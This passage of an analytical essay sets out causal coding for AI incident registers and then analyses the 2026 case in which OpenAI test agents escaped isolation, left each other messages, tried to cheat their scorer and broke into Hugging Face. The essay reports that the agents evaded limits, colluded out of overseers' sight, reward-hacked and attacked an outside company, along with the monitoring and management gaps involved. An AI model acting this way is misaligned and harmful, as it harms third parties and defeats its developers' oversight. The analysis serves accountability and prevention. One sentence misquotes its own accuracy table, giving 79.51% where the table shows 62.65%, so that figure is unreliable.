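The Australian method has critics too. "Probably" means a likelihood of at least 66%, which the country's aviation regulator considered too low. A coroner who examined a 2005 crash near Lockhart River doubted that anyone could judge human behaviour so precisely, and thought that more serious findings might need stronger evidence. The test also applies to each link separately, so uncertainty grows along the chain. The Bureau accepts some doubt about distant factors in order to give a fuller account.

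For a report on a single AI incident, the Australian approach is better. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, which adapts aviation methods to computer security, also favours contributing factors, because systems designed without a single point of failure rarely fail for a single reason. But a table that counts each incident once requires one cause per incident, which an unranked list does not identify. The investigator can leave the causes unranked, and a coder can later select one using a published rule, as coders do for deaths. A company that dislikes the result can object to the rule, but it has less reason to pressure the investigator.

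### How often coders agree

*The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) explains that the AI Incident Database supports several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify an incident differently. Having several schemes does not help when two people apply the same one to the same incident and choose different codes.

CSET's researchers refined their definitions and examples to reduce such disagreements, but Paeth and colleagues report that some remained, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experiences. They do not say how often annotators disagreed. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that its language model agrees with the consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but gives no figure either. Without one, the comparison is not very reassuring, because the experts may often disagree.

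Anyone who publishes a figure should allow for agreement by chance. A common measure is *Cohen's kappa*:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each attribute 70 of 100 incidents to AI and 30 to humans, and they agree on 80. If they had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means that their 80% agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

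Researchers have better figures for machines that code deaths. *Machine learning for automated cause-of-death classification from 2021 to 2022 in Korea* compared a model's answers with official statistics at three stages:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Turning the doctor's words into ICD codes | 79.51% |
| Choosing the provisional underlying cause | 95.35% |
| Predicting the final underlying cause | 62.65% |

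The model did very well at the task closest to applying WHO's selection rules. It did much worse at predicting the final cause (79.51%), probably because Korean officials revise the provisional choice using administrative data. A more capable model might improve on that score, but it could not reliably predict the revisions without the same data.

General text-generating models can do this work too. Coutinho, Correia and colleagues (2026), in *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models*, trained a fairly small one on Portuguese certificates. It coded the underlying cause at least about as accurately as the kind of classifier researchers normally use.

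Fixed rule engines such as Iris leave many death certificates for people to code. *The Swedish cause of death register* reports that Iris fully codes only about half of Sweden's certificates, and *Enhancing Australian Mortality Data to Meet Future Health Information Demands* gives a figure of about 65% for doctor-certified deaths in Australia. But Iris gives the same answer whenever it receives the same codes and uses the same tables, and it passes cases it can't handle to people. *Linking death registration and survey data* adds that Iris produces a text explanation of how it applied WHO's guidelines.

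A language model will usually give an answer even when the evidence is thin, and the answer may change when the supplier updates the model. Sweden's decision tables change every year too, but a statistician can look up which rules changed.

An AI incident register could use both a language model and a short program with fixed rules. The model would read the certifier's account, propose a code for each link and quote the passage that supports it. People would check a random sample of its coding, and the program would then select the cause to count. The certifier would still have to judge whether each link was plausible, because AI has no equivalent of WHO's long tables of accepted links for the program to use.

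### Changing categories without breaking the series

Categories for AI incidents go out of date faster than categories for diseases. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on technology from before transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". But if editors keep revising the categories, nobody can compare one year's counts with the next.

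The remedy is to code a sample of incidents under both schemes, as American statisticians did with death certificates when they calculated comparability ratios. The sample should be random and come from the last year under the old scheme. Coders should work from the original evidence without seeing the old codes. Some coders should also reapply the old scheme, because two people using the same scheme will disagree on some incidents, and the editors need to separate that disagreement from the effect of the new categories.

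Suppose that a register had 2,000 incidents last year. Under its new scheme, a careless user no longer counts as misuse if the product failed to warn them, and the incident moves to deployment choice. The editors also clarify the boundary between model flaws and deployment choices. They code 400 incidents both ways:

| Old category | New: model flaw | New: deployment choice | New: misuse | Old total |
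|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model flaw | 140 | 20 | 0 | 160 |
| Deployment choice | 10 | 70 | 0 | 80 |
| Misuse | 0 | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| New total | 150 | 130 | 120 | 400 |

The ratio for misuse is 120 ÷ 160, or 0.75. If the register recorded 800 cases of misuse last year, the comparable figure under the new scheme is 600. If it records 640 this year, misuse has apparently risen by about 7%, even though the published total fell by 20%.

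The sample is too small to prove a rise, because the 95% confidence interval for the comparable figure runs from about 550 to 650, which includes 640. But it is large enough to show that the new categories caused most or all of the apparent fall. The table also shows that 20 incidents left the model flaw category and 10 entered it, although the category's ratio of 0.94 suggests a small change.

Editors should do the same when they replace the language model that assigns the codes, even if the categories stay the same.

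### A record for both kinds of count

Counting a single headline cause for each incident gives clear, comparable totals and limits the extra weight given to incidents with long investigation reports. In a count of every cause, an incident with ten recorded causes adds ten entries, while an incident that nobody examined closely may add only one.

Counting only one cause also has disadvantages. A table that puts 85 harms under the model and 15 under the clinic doesn't show that 60 of the 100 needed both. Counting one cause also shifts blame. The developer's link in the chain usually comes first, so deployers benefit from a rule that counts the earliest link, and developers from one that counts the last. Whoever is left out of the table will feel less pressure to change.

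A register can keep most of the advantages by using the combination of causes as the headline category, much as WHO has a category for deaths from multiple drugs. Each of the clinic's harms would still be counted once, under model flaw with deployment choice (60), model flaw with user's breach (25), or deployment choice with user's breach (15).

This works only with a few broad categories. Three categories can form seven combinations, counting each category on its own, but ten can form 1,023. The detail should therefore go into the codes for the individual links. For the patient who received ten times the prescribed dose, the record could be as short as this:

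| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Incident number, version and date | 17, version 3, 30 June |
| Harm | Patient stopped breathing; two days in intensive care |
| Links, with dates, connections and confidence | The chain from the nurse's act back to the training data and the managers' decision |
| Code for each link | For example, "dose in the wrong unit" and "human check removed" |
| Contributing factors | Kidney disease (probable) |
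| Intent of each person in the chain | Nurse and managers: no harm intended |
| Headline | Model flaw with deployment choice |
| Single cause, with the rule used | Model flaw (earliest cause, rules version 1) |
| Certifier and coder | Independent investigator; register staff |

The certifier completes the harm, links, contributing factors and intent. The coder adds the rest, using these rules:

- A category counts towards the headline only if a known or probable link supports it. The model flaw qualifies because the assistant certainly confused the units, although its origin in the training data is only possible.
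- A category counts once per incident, however many links belong to it. Bishop and colleagues treat repeated mentions of a disease in the same way.
- A user's act counts as a breach only if it broke the instructions. This nurse followed the assistant's advice, as the clinic expected, so the act stays in the chain but not in the headline.
- "Other" has its own row, as "pending" and "undetermined" do.

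The single-cause field is for people who need one cause per incident, such as a researcher comparing the register with an older database. It should always appear with the name of the rule used to choose the cause, because a cause such as "model flaw" is the answer to only one particular question about the order of events.

The register should publish the combinations first and the count of every cause beside them, with a note that these counts overlap. A reader who knows the order of the causes can use the combinations (60, 25 and 15) to work out the totals for the earliest link, the last link, every cause and equal shares. The earliest-link totals alone (85, 15 and 0) aren't enough to recover the combinations, or to work out that restoring the pharmacist's check would have prevented 75 of the harms.

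## Four accounts of why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, is a hard case for such a record because the people who studied it mostly agree about the events but name different causes. During a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, agents that were supposed to work in isolation reached the internet, began communicating with one another, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They copied private code and a limited amount of other private data.

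### From the first signs to the shutdown

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report that dates the main events and the company's decisions.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | In training, agents with impossible tasks looked for ways round their limits and began leaving each other messages | No response recorded |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission, and an internal team saw this and some of the messages | Did not shut anything down |
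| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline and closed the weaknesses it had found |
| 7 July | | Resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | Did not notice |
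| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to its own agents | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | | Shut down the research models, finding one last version on 29 July |

*Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the incident as a 64-day sequence of operational failures, from 26 May to 29 July. Only the first 46 days, before the agents broke in, can help to explain why the break-in happened. The slow shutdown of the research models was a risk in itself, but it came after the agents had left Hugging Face, so it fails the but-for test.

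The decisions of 27 June and 7 July matter more. In June, responders knew that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not realise that this message board existed or what it meant. Their repairs happened to wipe the board, and the tests started again. So people in the company had the crucial fact ten days before the tests resumed, but the people in charge either did not learn of it or did not see its importance.

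### What each account examined

OpenAI had the most evidence and the most at stake. It built the models and ran the test, so it held both the training records and the records of its managers' decisions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives three causes. The models were *misaligned*, meaning that they acted against the goals of the people who had set their tasks. The company had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all of its internal tests. Staff had also responded poorly to early warnings. The company was still reviewing how it handles such warnings when it published this, so its account gives much less detail about the managers' part than about the models.

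According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first saw the incident mainly as a security problem and only later concluded that misaligned strategies had driven it. A register that had recorded the first explanation would have needed a second version within weeks.

The outside investigation was narrower. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how the agents worked together and why they joined in. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack.

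METR did not examine the earlier incidents in training, how well the safeguards worked, or OpenAI's own investigation, so the lack of criticism of managers in its report is not evidence that they acted well. The three people doing the work had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that it considered whether the report might deter other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

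In a Princeton University report, Nguyen and colleagues attribute the break-in to "conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards" and reject the description of the agents as "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned". They had no access to OpenAI and worked from public documents. Those documents are enough to show that OpenAI resumed the tests after two warnings, so the lack of access does not weaken that part of their case. However, they had to rely on OpenAI for nearly every date.

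They also misdate METR's figures. Their timeline puts the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under the alert of 27 June, but METR counted them on the second message board, in July. This makes the advice not to stop the test look more reckless than the evidence supports, since nobody has published how much activity the on-call staff could see in June.

The fourth account is a few sentences that an AI wrote for the OECD's incident monitor. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* says that a "malfunction during testing" had "directly led to" the attack, and adds that the entry does not represent the OECD's official views. It also says that no customer data was stolen. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements could be true if the agents accessed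 the data without copying it, but the OECD entry gives readers no indication that customer data was accessed.

### Filling in the certificate

The entries below combine the evidence from all four accounts.

| Line | Entry | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems, code and data | 11–13 July | Known |
| a (immediate cause) | About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Known |
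| b1 (a due to) | Agents tried to cheat on the test and went outside its limits | From 8 July | Known |
| b2 (and to) | The isolation failed, so agents reached the internet and one another | From 8 July | Known |
| b3 (and to) | Nobody noticed in time to stop the test | 8–11 July | Known |
| c1 (b1 due to) | The test included tasks that no model had ever solved | From 7 July | Probable |
| c2 (and to) | Agents wrongly believed that the scorer would reject the answers they had | From 8 July | Probable |
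| c3 (and to) | Training had rewarded cheating and unauthorised communication | May–June | Possible |
| c4 (b2 due to) | OpenAI resumed the tests before it understood what the agents had been doing | 7 July | Known |
| c5 (b1 and b3 due to) | OpenAI ran the test without its usual instructions and monitors | From 7 July | Probable |
| d (c4 due to) | Warnings in late May and on 27 June did not lead to a wider review | Late May–27 June | Probable |
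| Contributing factor | Some agents had far more time to reason than OpenAI's public products allow | From 7 July | Probable |

The evidence for the unsolved tasks (c1) is strong but indirect. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

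(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents given impossible tasks evidently looked for help. A rerun of the test without those tasks would show whether the agents would have stayed within their limits, but OpenAI has not published one.

For the monitors (c5), OpenAI reports that the system it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That comparison is a little generous, because it uses the company's August monitor, and by then OpenAI had used the incident to make its monitoring better at finding such behaviour. An alert also helps only if the people who receive it act on it, and the right people received one on 27 June but let the test continue.

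The missing instructions belong on the same line because they affected what the agents did. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise outside infrastructure during this test, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and software that come with its public products. This result supports both sides. An easy deployment choice could have prevented most of the behaviour, but a model that attacks other companies' computers unless told not to has something wrong with it.

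The test was meant to measure what the models could do at their most dangerous, so monitoring and restricting the agents as OpenAI does in its products would have interfered with it to some extent. Blocking hacking would have defeated the test's purpose. Reading the agents' reasoning would not have, so the decision not to monitor them is easier to criticise than the decision not to block hacking.

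Training (c3) is only a possible cause. OpenAI found episodes in which a model earned a reward after getting round its limits, and such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. OpenAI concludes that this "may have contributed". The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part under the same conditions, which also suggests that training made a difference. But nobody has trained a version of the main model without those rewards and put it through the same test. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. Investigators would need that access to assess the link to training.

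The agents' behaviour is better established than its cause. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. Others refused, and some called it unethical, so the conditions did not force every agent to take part. These refusals gave little protection because, according to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting such an attack, about 20 would start one, and once a few had found a way out, they could tell the rest.

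The certificate has two starting points, one in the models' training and one in the warnings that OpenAI did not follow up. Its headline is therefore "model flaw with deployment choice". If a table has room for only one cause and the rule is to take the earliest, the incident goes under model flaw, because agents were already looking for ways round their limits about two weeks before anyone at OpenAI noticed. Its classification in national statistics would then depend on a gap of only about two weeks.

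### How each account changes the entries

| Account | Changes to the certificate | Underlying cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeps every line, but gives most weight to the agents' behaviour (b1) and what lay behind it | Misaligned behaviour, together with missing safeguards |
| METR | Supplies most of the detail for b1, c1 and c2, and leaves c3 to d blank | None named |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Make c4, c5 and d the main chain, and treat the agents' behaviour as a result of the company's decisions | Management's failure to act on the warnings |
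| OECD monitor | Replaces lines b1 to d with "malfunction" | Malfunction |

None of the accounts disputes the harm or the immediate cause. They begin to differ at line b, in some cases only in emphasis. OpenAI calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident, and says its weak response to warnings "also contributed". The official findings on the Tempe crash used a similar order, with the operator's mistake first.

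OpenAI's two documents of 26 August differ even from each other on line d. In the blog post, some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while in the technical report they "could have". An engineer can treat the two phrases as the same, but a lawyer would notice the difference, because writing "should" admits that somebody made a mistake.

The monitor's entry, "malfunction", is the hardest to use. It could mean that the models behaved badly, that the isolation failed, or both. It is also a doubtful description of the models, which were supposed to find and exploit weaknesses and did so very well, but against the wrong target.

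### Disagreements about the facts

One factual dispute is about what the agents wanted. OpenAI first said, in July, that they had broken in to get test solutions, and Hugging Face reached a similar view. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Agents had already obtained answers that the scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly believed it would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's August account describes the same mistaken belief, so it is closer to METR's account than the two summaries suggest.

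The right remedy depends on the answer. Keeping the solutions somewhere safer would not have deterred agents that were trying to study the scorer. Correcting the agents' false belief would also have been a poor remedy, even though the belief passes the but-for test. If they had known that the scorer would accept any correct answer, they would probably have left Hugging Face alone and cheated without anyone noticing.

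A second dispute is over whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices.

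Both sides are partly right, because they describe the event at different levels of detail. OpenAI could hardly have predicted the exact route, since the agents got out through weaknesses that nobody had known about. But its staff could have expected another attempt, because they had already seen agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission, and had seen agents take control of an internal service days before the tests resumed. On the evidence so far, California has the stronger argument.

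According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. If that is right, it will be difficult to defend calling such incidents "rare", though only those from before 7 July could have warned the people who resumed the tests. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it does not support the argument that the problem was unexpected.

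The case may end without a finding on the cause. California is suing under its laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, partly claiming that OpenAI misled people about its safety. A court could accept that claim without deciding why the agents attacked Hugging Face, so a verdict for the state would not by itself settle any line of the certificate.

Two other questions depend on documents that the public has not seen. One is who at OpenAI knew what on 7 July. Nguyen and colleagues write that OpenAI "ignored" the first signs, which treats the company as a single person, while OpenAI says its leaders had not understood them. Internal messages could show which account is more accurate. The Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries, and some of them can demand such records.

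The other is what the agents' instructions said. Interconnects AI argues that people need to know whether anyone had told the models not to hack outside systems, and whether their training had covered this. An agent that broke an explicit rule has a different flaw from one that was never given the rule. Some agents did reason that the task did not ask them to attack an outside company, but this does not show that they disobeyed an order.

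### Disagreements about what the answer is for

More evidence would not settle the argument over the word "rogue", because the people who object to it want an explanation of the break-in for a different purpose. Nguyen and colleagues write for investigators who must hold somebody accountable. They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, and that an inquiry that begins with the model's behaviour "risks building the company's defense for it". Klonick (2026) similarly argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

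Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, goes further and blames the incident on neglect of "very basic engineering practices" that "could have perfectly prevented" it. She is largely right about the neglect, given the missing monitors. But "perfectly" is too strong, because OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand without finding the weaknesses, and people had already dismissed one alert.

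Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* disagrees. It accepts that OpenAI had turned off some of the usual guardrails and may have set up the test badly, but argues that anyone who plays down the event by denying that it was a misaligned AI going rogue is missing the point. This claim is about what matters for the future, because people who expect much more capable models want to know what such a model will do when its safeguards fail, as they eventually will.

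The dispute matters less for deciding who is accountable here than it did at PocketOS, where blaming the model pointed to one company and blaming the permissions pointed to another. OpenAI trained the models, chose the test, left out the monitors and resumed the runs, so it is accountable under both branches of the certificate. Which branch is blamed could still affect how seriously a court views OpenAI's conduct, because failing to train out an unfamiliar behaviour is easier to excuse than carrying on after two warnings.

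The OECD monitor has two entries for the break-in, which is a more basic problem for counting incidents than its choice of words. The second entry, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), combines the break-in with incidents involving Meta's and Anthropic's models. Anyone who adds up the entries will count OpenAI's incident twice and may not count the others at all. A careless reader could also conclude that all three companies' models attacked Hugging Face. The two entries also describe the cause differently, the first as a malfunction and the second as systems "acting autonomously beyond their intended constraints".

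Choosing only one of the accounts would do the most harm to prevention. If OpenAI had fixed only its management, by setting clear rules on who may stop a test and monitoring every run, it would probably have caught these agents. But the models would have kept the same tendencies, and OpenAI expects that other developers' models, including ones that anybody can download, will soon be about as capable. Many of those will run with nobody reading their reasoning. If OpenAI had retrained only the models, the next test would still have depended on the judgment of an on-call employee, like the one who decided on 27 June that there was no need to stop.

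The company says it now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also says it is training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule would have reversed the burden of proof on 27 June.
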